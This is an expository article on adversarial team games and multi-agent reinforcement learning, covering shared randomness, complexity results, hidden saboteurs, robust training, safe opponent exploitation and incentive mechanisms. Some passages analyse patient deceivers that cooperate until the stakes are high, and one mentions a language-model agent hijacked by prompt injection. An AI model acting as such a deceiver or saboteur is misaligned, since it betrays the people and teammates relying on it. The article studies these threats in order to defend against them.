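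### How much the coin is worth

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, call the ratio between the guarantees with and without a shared coin the price of uncorrelation. They scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. With *n* players, including the opponent, and *m* actions each, they prove that the ratio is never more than

$$m^{\,n-2}.$$

For the small game, the bound is 2. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 equals this bound, so no game of the same size has a larger ratio. With four teammates and ten actions each, the bound is 1,000.

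The proof shows how the team can do without the coin. It starts from the best correlated plan. One member plays each action with the same overall probability as in that plan, and each of the others picks uniformly among the actions the plan ever assigns to them. Each of the plan's joint actions then occurs with at least $1/m^{n-2}$ of its original probability, so the team keeps at least that share of its guaranteed payoff.

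Basilico and colleagues also measured the ratio in random games, using 100 games for each combination of players and actions. With two teammates, it fell to about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, far below the worst case. It rose with the number of players but stayed close to 1 on average, even with four teammates. Celli and Gatti found similar results in random games of several moves. In games with two teammates and 2,048 possible endings, private communication during play can raise a team's guarantee to more than 45 times what it gets with a shared coin, but on average it less than doubled the guarantee.

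These averages may understate what a designed team would lose, because a random payoff table also rewards many joint choices that don't match, while the small game rewards only matching ones. In price competition between firms, one economically structured class of games that Basilico and colleagues tested, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

### Open to teammates, closed to opponents

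Teammates who only have to work with each other benefit from being as predictable as possible. Their conventions can be public, so a newcomer can learn them and join in. Agents that face an opponent need to hide their next move, but not the probabilities they use to choose it. If a team faces an opponent, its members need to predict each other's moves without letting anyone else predict them, which they can do by basing their moves on a shared coin flip that they keep secret.

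A signalling game from Carminati and colleagues shows how this works for messages. Player 1 sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit. Its teammate, player 2, and their opponent, player 3, then guess the bit player 1 saw. The team scores 1 if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong, and −1 otherwise. An honest announcement helps both guessers equally. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 is right half the time and player 3 is wrong half the time, so the team wins one game in four and averages −1/2.

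If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand, player 1 can tell the truth on heads and announce the opposite on tails. The coin serves as a one-bit encryption key, so player 2 can always decode the message, while player 3 learns nothing from it and guesses right half the time. The team's average rises to 0.

The team can make its plan public as long as it keeps the key secret. In the game with two teammates, suppose the opponent learns the result of the shared coin with probability ℓ. When it does, it copies the team's choice, so the guarantee falls to (1 − ℓ)/2. If ℓ is above 1/2, this is less than the 1/4 that separate, secret coins guarantee. A clock that the opponent can also read helps only if the team keeps secret how it turns times into choices, and a traitor inside the team could reveal that.

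The team also needs a new draw for each game. If it reuses an envelope, an opponent who has seen the last game knows part of the team's plan.

### Finding the plans

A coin flip shared by teammates can make planning easier and increase their reward. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) notes that a team with identical rewards and correlated strategies is equivalent to a single player. If the game is written as a payoff table, linear programming can find the best plan, though the table grows exponentially with the number of teammates.

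Without the coin, the members' probabilities multiply each other, and the problem can have several local optima. One method uses linear programming to improve one member's probabilities at a time. Basilico and colleagues found that this usually came close to the best known value in random games, but the result depends on the starting point. In the small game, if both members start by picking 1, the method stays at a value of 0 because neither member can improve on it alone, while starting with fair coins is already optimal.

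Two papers from 2026 largely settle how hard these problems are. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, consider the easier task of finding any Nash equilibrium of a payoff table, good or bad, when the players toss separate coins. Carminati and colleagues consider a team's best guarantee in a game written out as a tree:

| | Table, any equilibrium, separate coins | Tree, best guarantee, separate coins | Tree, best guarantee, shared coin |
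|---|---|---|---|
| One against one, perfect recall | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Team against one | CLS-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Team against team | PPAD-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |

CLS is a subclass of PPAD containing search problems that can be solved by continuous local improvement. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for NP problems, and Σ₂ᴾ contains those that a nondeterministic machine can solve in polynomial time with the same oracle.

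The PPAD result holds with only two players on each side, so finding an equilibrium between two teams of two is as hard as finding one among players with arbitrary rewards. The result also covers approximate equilibria. Sabbadin and Vinyals note that when a team faces one opponent, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and in the inverse of the permitted error. Anagnostides and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists for two teams unless P equals PPAD. They think this explains why some natural learning methods had failed to converge in games of two against two.

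For games of many moves, most algorithms compute plans that use a shared coin. Celli and Gatti build the team's list of fixed joint policies one at a time, a method known as column generation. Each round adds the policy that does best against the opponent's strategy in the latest solution, and the method stops when that policy is already on the list. The double oracle algorithm works similarly but limits the opponent to a list as well.

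In the game with two teammates, suppose the opponent starts with a fair coin and the team replies with "both pick 1". The opponent's solution to the small game is then to pick 1, and the team's best reply is "both pick 0". With both plans on the list, the team's solution is to choose between them with equal probability, and the opponent's is a fair coin again. The team's best reply to the coin is already on the list, so the method stops at the correct value of 1/2.

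The list needs only fixed joint policies because a team gains nothing by randomising against an opponent whose policy is given. Finding the team's best reply is the hard step because it is NP-hard.

Carminati and colleagues avoid it by replacing the team with a coordinator like that of Nayyar and colleagues, a single player who hands out prescriptions and never forgets. The program tracks the set of positions still possible and works out how each combination of prescriptions would change it. If two lines of play lead to the same set, the program stores what follows only once. In three-player Kuhn poker with eight cards, this reduces a game of 618 million positions to a graph with 1.8 million points for the team.

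The program then uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker. The two sides play each other repeatedly, and at each decision point the program shifts probability towards the prescriptions that would have brought more reward so far. Averaged over all rounds, the two sides' policies approach an equilibrium.

The table compares this method with an improved form of column generation in games of two against one. Leduc is a slightly larger poker game than Kuhn, and in Liar's Dice players bid on hidden dice. *k* measures how much private information the team's members can have, and in Kuhn poker it is twice the number of cards. Times include setup and solving to an accuracy of 0.0001.

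| Game | Positions | *k* | Coordinator's graph | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 98,606 | 10 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, more bets | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | Over 6 h |
| Liar's Dice, 4-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

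The amount of private information affects the new method more than the size of the game does. In games where players remember their own actions, the work per round of learning grows at worst in proportion to 3 to the power *k*, which is 81 for the second Leduc game and about 280 billion for Kuhn poker with twelve cards. Column generation does not have to list all the prescriptions, so it can handle many cards, but it slows down when the game has many decision points. The new method also works for games between two teams, and solved Liar's Dice with two teams of three and two-sided dice in 15 seconds.

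## What is lost when agents are wrongly trusted or distrusted

Methods for games between teams take as given which agents are on which side. An agent that lacks this information, or has it wrong, may rely on another agent that lets it down or turn away one that would have helped.

Suppose an agent can start a joint project or take a safe option. Its payoff from the project depends on whether its partner joins:

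| | Partner joins | Partner does not join |
|---|---|---|
| Start the joint project | 10 | 0 |
| Take the safe option | 7 | 7 |

Misplaced trust costs the agent 7, and misplaced distrust costs it 3. If the partner joins with probability *p*, the project is worth 10*p* on average, so starting it pays when *p* is at least 0.7. The threshold also follows from the two losses:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{loss from misplaced trust}}{\text{loss from misplaced trust} + \text{loss from misplaced distrust}} = \frac{7}{7+3} = 0.7.$$

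Suppose relying on a partner yields 10 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, while the safe choice always yields 7. A team model in effect sets *p*, the probability that the partner cooperates, to 1, and a worst-case analysis sets it to 0, like the "friend" and "foe" labels in Littman's algorithm. If *p* is really 0.5, an agent that relies on its partner averages 5 when it could have had 7. If *p* is 0.9, an agent that assumes the worst gets 7 when it could have averaged 9. If *p* is 0.7, both choices are worth 7, but an agent that knew in advance what its partner would do would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2.1 to find out.

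### How trust grows, and how a deceiver can use it

An agent can often watch its partner before deciding. Suppose a willing partner grants 90% of small requests and an unwilling one grants 30%. Each granted request multiplies the odds that the partner is willing by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. An agent that starts at even odds reaches a probability of 0.75 after one granted request, which is enough to start the project. A refusal would then lower the probability to 0.3, and it would take two more granted requests to get back above 0.7.

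Sometimes the only way to find out is to start a project. An agent that looks one round ahead and puts *p* at 0.6 takes the safe option, learns nothing, and does the same in every later round, even if its partner would have joined every time. Now let the agent look further ahead, over *T* rounds with a partner that either always joins or never does. A trial costs 7 once if it fails, and gains 3 in every round if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile if

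$$3Tp > 7(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{7}{7 + 3T}.$$

With ten rounds to go, the threshold falls from 0.7 to about 0.19.

This reasoning fails if the partner can choose when to be helpful. Suppose nine ordinary projects are followed by one with ten times the stakes. The last project is worth 100 if the partner joins and nothing otherwise, while the safe option is worth 70. A deceptive partner could join the first nine and stay out of the last. An agent that trusted this partner every time would gain 27 over the first nine projects and lose 70 on the last, compared with always playing safe.

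An agent that has only considered partners who always join or never join is certain which kind it has after the first project. A more careful agent might start with probabilities of 0.5 for a willing partner, 0.3 for a patient deceiver and 0.2 for an unwilling partner. The first success rules out the unwilling partner and raises the probability of a willing one to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The next eight successes don't change this probability, because a deceiver would have joined those projects too. The agent should therefore take the 70, though different starting probabilities could change that choice.

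Sun and Wang (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. A component is Byzantine if it can fail in arbitrary ways while appearing to work. In their model, a controller plans a joint action for a team, but an unknown group of members can replace their own parts of it. The controller sees its plan, the reward and the state, but not what the members did. The model could describe a fleet of vehicles, or a team of language-model agents in which an outsider has taken over one agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads.

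In a simple example, a controller chooses between two routes, and one team member can either help or sabotage the trip. Sabotage does no harm on one route and reduces the reward from 1 to 0 on the other, but the controller does not know which is which. As long as the member helps, both routes earn 1, so the controller cannot learn from experience which one is vulnerable. It will sometimes use the vulnerable route, even if it knows which member is disloyal. Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can avoid this problem in general. Over *K* rounds, the total shortfall in the reward the controller can guarantee may be *K*/2 or more, even though the team received the full reward every time.

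They split the shortfall in each round into two parts. Let $v^*$ be the best reward that any policy can guarantee, $W(\pi_k)$ the reward that the policy used in round *k* guarantees, and $m_k$ the expected reward given how the disloyal members actually behaved. Then

$$v^* - W(\pi_k) = \big(v^* - m_k\big) + \big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big).$$

Sun and Wang's learning method limits the total of the first part over *K* rounds to the order of √*K*, so its average per round shrinks towards zero or below. The second part measures how far the disloyal members are holding back, which the controller can't observe. If they always do their worst, this part is zero and the controller learns to protect the team. A saboteur who behaves well for now is therefore harder to prepare for. The method also relies on a planning step that nobody has shown how to do quickly.

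The controller's best defence depends on what the disloyal members can see. Randomising gains the controller nothing if they see its plan for each step before they act, but it can be essential if they have to act without seeing the plan.

### Why plans for loyal members break

A joint policy that is best for a loyal team may contain no useful instructions for dealing with a disloyal member. If the team never reaches some history *h* when every member follows the policy, then what the policy prescribes after *h* does not affect its value *V*(π), and a planner that maximises *V*(π) can fill in those instructions arbitrarily. A learning program has the same gap, because it gets no practice in situations that never arise. For example, two robots that have always carried a table together may have learned nothing about what to do when one lets go.

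The best plan for a loyal team leaves out precautions against disloyalty. If a scout's reports are always true, checking them takes time and never changes a decision, so a planner drops the checks. The other members then act on whatever the scout reports, and one false report can mislead them all.

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) studies teams of units in StarCraft II, a video game in which armies fight each other. When one unit of a trained team broke down and began to act at random, a second, healthy unit also stopped acting sensibly. The paper also notes that a full team had little incentive to learn anything beyond attacking, because that was enough to win, but the same attack failed when members broke down.

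### One bad member in a trained team

Researchers often test teams on StarCraft battles in which a separate policy controls each unit and all the units on one side share a reward. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took a trained team of five that almost always won, and changed how one of its members behaved. The other four kept their original policies. The table gives results over 500 games for each version:

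| How the fifth member chose its actions | Average reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| By its original policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| By a policy trained to reduce the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The hostile member typically walked away and hid until its team was almost beaten. A member that acted at random did nearly as much damage, so most of the damage did not depend on malice. Lin and colleagues got almost the same result by slightly altering what the member observed, without controlling it directly.

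These results do not show how much of the loss was due to broken coordination, because a team with a useless member also has one fewer fighter. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a partial comparison. A trained team of eleven marines normally beat eleven computer-controlled marines every time, but it failed badly when one member turned traitor. A trained team of ten could beat eleven almost every time, so ten loyal marines are enough to win. However, the winning ten had trained as a team of ten, while the ten loyal marines on the losing team had trained with an eleventh.

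### Treating loyalty as a hidden type

One defence is for each member to keep estimating who is loyal. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats loyalty as part of an agent's private type. At the start of each game, a random draw determines whether one member is hostile. The hostile member tries to minimise the team's reward, and the others don't know who it is.

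Earlier methods mostly prepared a team for all the possible traitors at once, weighted by how likely each was at the start. Li, Guo and colleagues instead have each member update these probabilities as it plays. After a history *h*, the loyal members aim for

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid h)\, \min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi),$$

where θ specifies who is loyal, π contains the loyal members' policies, and $\hat\pi$ is the hostile member's policy. The maximum and minimum make this partly a zero-sum game, so the best policies may have to be random, unlike those of a loyal team.

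A member could calculate $P(\theta \mid h)$ exactly only if it knew the others' policies, so Li, Guo and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it. They train the network on games labelled with who was hostile. In later games, the network has to rely on what the member itself has seen and done. They train the hostile policy at the same time, and update it faster than the loyal policies so that the loyal members always face a strong opponent.

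Li, Guo and colleagues tested the method on a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle. When one member was hostile and trained to do as much damage as possible, the team's reward was close to the highest possible in each task, and about as high as when the members were told who was hostile. With no hostile member, the team did about as well as one trained by MAPPO, a standard method. Averaged over several kinds of disturbance, the team's reward was about 6% higher than with other methods in the matrix game and the foraging task, and 25% higher in StarCraft.

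In the replays, a hostile unit in teams trained by some older methods could lead two others away from the fight, leaving the last one to face three enemies. In a team trained to be robust but without estimates of loyalty, a hostile unit moved forward, and two damaged units retreated as if help were coming, which exposed a weaker ally. The units that kept estimating loyalty concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time and shielded weak allies.

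In the StarCraft task, four marines fought three, so the loyal members still had an even fight after discounting the traitor. Knowing who is disloyal would help less in a task that needs every member. The method also assumes that there is at most one hostile member and that its loyalty doesn't change during the game.

### Practising with broken teams

Other defences train the team to manage when cooperation fails, without trying to identify the disloyal member. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) observe that a team trained to handle trouble with one member learns to send others to help, and then fails if the helpers get into trouble too. Their training method, WALL, includes such chains of failures so that the team learns not to depend on any particular group of members.

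A year later, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that teams trained by WALL often did well against the disturbances they had practised with, but much worse when the links between members broke down in other ways. Their method, IBAL, trains teams with these links broken. At the start of each practice game, it splits the team at random into two groups and removes the parts of each member's observations that depend most on what the other group does. It also sometimes replaces one group's actions with actions that have as little connection as possible to the other group's, and does so more often as the team improves.

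To test the result, Lee, Kang and colleagues disabled one randomly chosen unit. They compared IBAL with two variants that disturbed the same observations in other ways during training:

| What training did to the selected observations | Wins, eight marines | Wins, mixed army |
|---|---|---|
| Removed them | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Added random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Changed them in misleading ways | 38.5% | 77.6% |

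Most of the other methods tested did much worse when units were missing, but the teams trained by IBAL had learned to adapt. When one marine became vulnerable, a healthier one moved forward to hold the line. In the mixed army, when the healing unit had been driven off, damaged units went to it for treatment and then returned to the fight.

If too many team members are cut off at once during training, cooperation breaks down so badly that the team struggles to learn anything. On one map with five units a side, the best setting cut off at most one member at a time.

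### What protection costs a loyal team

When everyone is loyal, a policy chosen to withstand disloyalty can do no better than the team's best joint policy. In the joint project, an agent that protects itself completely gives up 3 whenever its partner would have joined. Sometimes an agent can protect itself without giving anything up. If the penalty for splitting up is −2, for example, a rescuer should follow its signal whether the other rescuer is a friend or an enemy.

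Training rarely finds the best joint policy, however, so a method designed for robustness may also produce a better team under normal conditions. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) found that preparing a team for changed conditions did not necessarily lower its performance in the original ones, and sometimes improved it. The paper suggests that robust training helps members handle errors they already face when they have to act separately on partial information. Its tests changed the environment, for example by making sightings of the enemy noisier, but did not include disloyal members. Lee, Kang and colleagues report a similar result in a more random version of the StarCraft battles, where IBAL did better than the other methods even without disturbance.

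Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 82,620 experiments on teams of agents in simulations of robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, using 13 types of disturbance. The teams that cooperated best under normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances best. This link weakened as the disturbances grew more severe, so designers can't rely on a team's normal performance to predict whether it will withstand severe ones.

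Protection against one kind of disturbance also did not carry over well to another. Teams that coped with disturbed actions did not necessarily cope with disturbed observations, and teams that coped with small disturbances to every member did not necessarily cope with a large disturbance to one. Li, Mao and colleagues cite the loyalty-estimating method of 2023 as an example of a defence against bad actions that left a team vulnerable to bad observations, although the original paper had reported that it handled both in its own tests. According to *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), a filter that detects false messages can also quickly become less effective once malicious agents know about it and adapt.

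Some of the vulnerability comes from ordinary engineering choices. To shorten training, many programs give all members of a team the same neural network. Li, Mao and colleagues found that this often made teams worse, both normally and under disturbance, particularly where members had different jobs. Keeping the version of the team with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and recovery, rather than the last version, also helped, because robustness often kept changing after ordinary performance levelled off. With the best settings for each task, performance rose by 53% under normal conditions and by 35% under disturbance. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same measures they reported.

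### Risking only what an opponent has given away

An agent that expects enemies can use a maximin policy to protect itself from all of them, but it may earn little against a weak one. In matching pennies, for example, an agent that flips a fair coin against the machine that shows heads 60% of the time breaks even on average, while always showing heads would earn it 0.2 per round. But always showing heads would lose 1 per round if someone set the machine to always show tails.

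In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm published methods for exploiting a weak opponent in a repeated zero-sum game without risking the value of the game, which is the average payoff that a maximin policy guarantees. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), earlier work had conjectured that this was impossible. The methods depend on gifts, which are mistakes by the opponent that give the agent more than the value of the game even while it plays safe. The agent can then risk as much as it has gained from these gifts.

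To see how this works, suppose that the opponent in matching pennies can also pass, which gives the agent ½. A good opponent never passes, so the value of the game is still 0. The agent starts with a fair coin and keeps an account of its gifts:

1. The opponent passes once, and the account rises to ½.
2. The agent believes that the opponent prefers heads. It shows heads with probability ¾, which would lose ½ on average if the opponent showed tails. The account covers that loss.
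3. If the opponent shows heads, the account rises to 1, and the agent can now afford to show heads every time. If the opponent shows tails, the account falls to 0 and the agent goes back to the fair coin.

The account has to record the average result of the agent's probabilities against the opponent's choice, not whether the agent happened to win. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin in the first round and, if it wins, always shows heads in the second. The first win is luck, because a fair coin averages zero against either choice by the opponent. An opponent who shows tails in the second round makes the agent lose 1 half the time, so the agent's expected total over the two rounds is −½.

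Without the option to pass, a fair coin never adds anything to the account, so the agent can't safely exploit even the machine that favours heads.

Some newer methods accept a limited risk instead. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) starts from a policy that guarantees a known value $v_{\text{ref}}$, and allows the agent to use any policy *x* for which

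$$\min_y V(x, y) \ge v_{\text{ref}} - \rho,$$

where *y* is the opponent's policy and ρ is the permitted loss. With ρ = ½ in ordinary matching pennies, the agent could show heads with probability ¾ from the start and would earn 0.1 per round against the machine. But the limit applies to each policy separately, so an opponent who saw what was happening could take ½ in round after round.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates the best reply to each policy before the agent uses it, so the agent knows how much it could lose, and adjusts the permitted loss between rounds. This calculation requires a game small enough to solve exactly. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines maximin play with a method that learns from past results, and shows that an agent can exploit weak opponents with almost no expected risk.

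### Where the guarantee stops

These methods are designed for two-player zero-sum games, in which an opponent who departs from equilibrium can never hurt an agent that plays its own equilibrium policy. In other games, such a departure can hurt the agent. For example, if both partners prefer the joint project to working alone, it is an equilibrium for one to start it and the other to join. But if the second partner fails to join by mistake, the agent that started the project still loses 7.

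An agent can still play a maximin policy in such a game, but it may give up a lot by doing so. A willing partner would let it have more than the maximin value, which a competent enemy would never do. The account of gifts doesn't help either, because an agent that takes the safe option gets exactly 7 whatever its partner does. The account therefore stays at 0, and the agent can never use it to start a project.

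The agent can get started if it accepts a limited loss at the start. With an initial allowance of 7, it can try one project. Each time its partner joins, the agent gets 3 more than it would have from the safe option and adds this to the allowance. After nine successes the allowance is 34. The tenth project, at ten times the stakes, would risk 70, so the agent declines it and the patient deceiver gains nothing by waiting. The agent doesn't need to estimate how common deceivers are. But if its partner was honest, the agent has given up a gain of 30 by declining.

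*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise for games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players. The agent assumes that each other player will, with some fixed probability, choose the action that is worst for the agent, and will otherwise play a best response. If the agent has a model of another player's habits, it can use that instead of the worst case. This lets the agent benefit from cooperation, but someone has to choose the probability, and the agent may do worse than its maximin value if the choice is wrong.

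### Telling whether goals overlap

Trust can be misplaced even in a friendly agent, because it may want something else. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* gives the example of two friends who should share a journey if they have the same destination, but not if they are going in opposite directions. In the paper, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas study a learner whose teammates' goals may overlap with its own completely, partly or not at all.

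In their first task, two agents move around a grid. Each corner gives an agent a reward of 1 or 0, depending on that agent's goals, but only if both agents go there. A tile in the centre is worth 0.2 to an agent that reaches it alone. Agents can't leave a corner or the centre once they reach it. Going to a corner worth 1 is therefore the better choice if the chance that the other agent will come is above 0.2. This threshold is much lower than in the joint project because the alternative is worth so little. The learner sees a noisy cue to its teammate's goals and can also watch where the teammate goes.

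In the second task, agents collect apples, oranges and plums. Each agent wants only some kinds of fruit, and some pieces take two agents to pick. A learner can go wrong by collecting fruit it doesn't want, by waiting for help that won't come, or by settling for small pieces when its teammate would have helped with a large one.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose GRILL, a method that learns how to reach goals separately from which goal to choose. It learns how to reach them by imitating recordings of other agents, since picking an apple takes the same movements whoever wants it, and it learns which goal to choose by trial and error. They compared it with PPO, a general learning method with no special treatment of teammates, and with two methods designed to model them.

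When goals overlapped in the grid task, all the methods scored about as well as a program that knew everyone's goals. When goals didn't overlap, the methods all went to corners too often, and the PPO learner chose the centre less than 30% of the time. The low threshold may be part of the reason, because an agent that ignores the cue loses only 0.2 on a wasted trip and can gain 0.8 from a successful one.

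The fruit task separated the methods more clearly. At every level of goal overlap, at least 90% of the goals that GRILL agents pursued were worthwhile, meaning that the agent would be rewarded for the fruit and could get it alone or with a teammate who would be rewarded too. Agents using the other methods often pursued fruit that would bring them no reward or that they could not pick. GRILL agents distrusted their teammates a little too much, and when goals overlapped they missed opportunities to cooperate slightly more often than the others did. They still earned more overall because they wasted much less effort.

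A second version of GRILL also learned to predict the teammate's next action. This raised its average reward in the fruit task by only 5.5% when the cue was clear, but by 95% when the cue was very noisy and by 143% when there was no cue. The teammate's actions could therefore make up for much of the missing information. The cues in these tests were never deliberately false. A teammate that wanted help with its own fruit could gain by falsely signalling that it shared the learner's goals, and the learner would then have to judge the teammate by its actions.

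## When self-interested agents can be treated as a team

A teammate sends false signals because it gains from them. Changing its incentives may make it honest and helpful out of self-interest, and a planner can then use a team model without assuming loyalty. Payments, repeated interaction and enforceable agreements can all have this effect, and in some games self-interested agents coordinate without any of them. None of these methods works against a saboteur that wants the team to fail regardless of the consequences for itself.

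An analyst can use a team model to predict what self-interested agents will do or to advise them on what to aim for. A model that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for the other.

### Payments that make honesty pay

Suppose an organiser wants to carry out a project only if its total value to two agents is positive. Agent 1 values the project at 6 and agent 2 values it at −4, perhaps because of disturbance from the building work. The total is 2, so the project should go ahead. But only the agents know these values, and if the organiser simply asks, agent 2 can stop the project by claiming −10.

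The organiser can remove the temptation to misreport by paying each agent the value that the other reports if the project goes ahead, or charging it if that value is negative. If the agents truthfully report values of 6 and −4, agent 1 gets 6 − 4 = 2 and agent 2 gets −4 + 6 = 2, so each receives the team's total. If agent 2 claims −10 instead, the organiser cancels the project and agent 2 gets nothing.

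The same argument works for any values. If agent *i*'s true value is $v_i$ and the other agent reports $r_j$, agent *i* gets $v_i + r_j$ with the project and 0 without it. It wants the project exactly when $v_i + r_j$ is positive, and an honest report produces that decision, even if the other agent lies.

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves designed such payments for a company whose divisions share a scarce resource. Each manager knows the conditions in one division and reports them to the head of the company, who divides the resource. A manager who cares only about the division's own profit may lie to get more of it. The head therefore adds a payment to that profit:

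$$C_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \neq i} v_j \,\Big|\, \text{reports}\Big] - A_i.$$

The first term is the profit the head expects from the rest of the company, and $A_i$ is a fixed charge. Each manager's income now rises and falls with the company's expected profit. Groves proved that if the other managers report honestly and decide well, each manager does best to do the same. The head does not have to check the reports. The proof requires that the divisions affect each other only through the head's decision, and that no manager's observations contain information about another division.

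Giving every manager a share of the company's profit would also align their goals, but each would then lose money whenever another made a poor decision. Under Groves's scheme, a manager's pay depends on the others' reports but not on how well they run their divisions afterwards. Paying each manager a plain wage for making the right decision avoids both problems, but the head would have to know which decision was right.

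The payments need not add up to zero. In the example, the organiser collects 4 from agent 1 and pays 6 to agent 2, which leaves it 2 short. If the payments are money, someone has to cover the shortfall. Groves did not treat the shortfall as a defect, because the payments could instead be scores that measure success.

A fixed charge of 1 to each agent would balance the budget for these values but not for others. Each agent's charge can also depend on the other's report without spoiling the incentive to be honest, but even then the budget can't always be balanced. Suppose agent 1's value is 6 or 2 and agent 2's is −4 or −8. The project goes ahead only for (6, −4), so the two charges must add up to 2 in that case and to 0 in the other three. The charges for (6, −4) and (2, −8) must therefore total 2, while those for (6, −8) and (2, −4) must total 0. But both totals contain the same four charges,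 because each agent's charge depends only on the other's report, so no charges can meet all the conditions.

Edward Clarke proposed a version in which the organiser never loses money. It charges an agent only if that agent's report changes the decision, and the charge equals the other agent's loss. Agent 1 would pay 4, which the organiser would keep, and agent 2 would receive nothing. Agent 2 would be left with −4 and would refuse to take part if it could.

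Groves also assumed that each manager acts alone. A scheme that makes honesty best for each agent separately can be easy for a group to cheat. If both agents in the project example add 10 to their reports, agent 1 gets 6 + 6 = 12 and agent 2 gets −4 + 16 = 12, while the organiser pays out 22 instead of 2. Neither agent loses by keeping to this plan, because its own exaggeration raises only the other's payment.

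### Games that selfish agents climb together

In some games no payments are needed to make selfish agents behave like a team, though the team may have a strange goal. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied these potential games in 1996. A game is a potential game if a single function Φ of the joint policy records every agent's gain from changing its own policy:

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

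Every team model is a potential game in which Φ is the shared value. In any potential game with finitely many fixed joint policies, agents who take turns improving their own rewards raise Φ each time, so they eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. A modeller can thus predict their behaviour by treating them as a team whose reward is Φ. Like a real team, they may stop at an equilibrium where Φ is low and can be raised only if several agents change their policies together.

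The highest peak of Φ may also be a bad place for the agents. The prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, is a potential game:

| | Total reward | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| One defects | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 3 |

The first player to defect gains 5 − 3 = 2, and the second gains 1 − 0 = 1. Each defection raises the potential Φ but lowers the players' total reward, and they end at the worst outcome for the pair. A team model predicts their behaviour correctly if its reward is Φ, but not if its reward is their total, even though the total describes what they would like to achieve.

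The price of anarchy measures such a gap. For costs, it is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In the standard example, from the economist Arthur Pigou, many drivers travel between two towns. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes *x* hours if a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the trip lasts an hour. If half of them took each road, the average would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of an hour, which is the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3.

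The average travel time is $1 - x + x^2$, which is lowest at *x* = ½. Selfish drivers instead behave as if they were minimising

$$\Phi(x) = 1 - x + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2,$$

which is lowest at *x* = 1. The two functions differ because a driver who joins the second road counts the delay there but ignores the extra delay to everyone already on it.

A toll on the second road equivalent to half an hour of travel time would correct this. With half the drivers on each road, travel time plus any toll would amount to an hour on either road, so nobody would want to switch. But the drivers would be no better off unless someone returned the toll money to them.

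Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any road network where travel times are constant or rise linearly with traffic. It can be much larger if roads clog suddenly. If the second road takes $x^{10}$ hours, for example, the ratio is about 3.5.

*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) uses the Braess paradox network, which also has a ratio of 4/3. Drivers can take one of two routes, each with a stretch that always takes an hour and a stretch that slows down with traffic. A fast link lets them take both of the stretches that slow down. In equilibrium everyone does so, and the trip takes two hours. If drivers split evenly between the two original routes, it would take 1.5 hours, so they would all be better off without the link.

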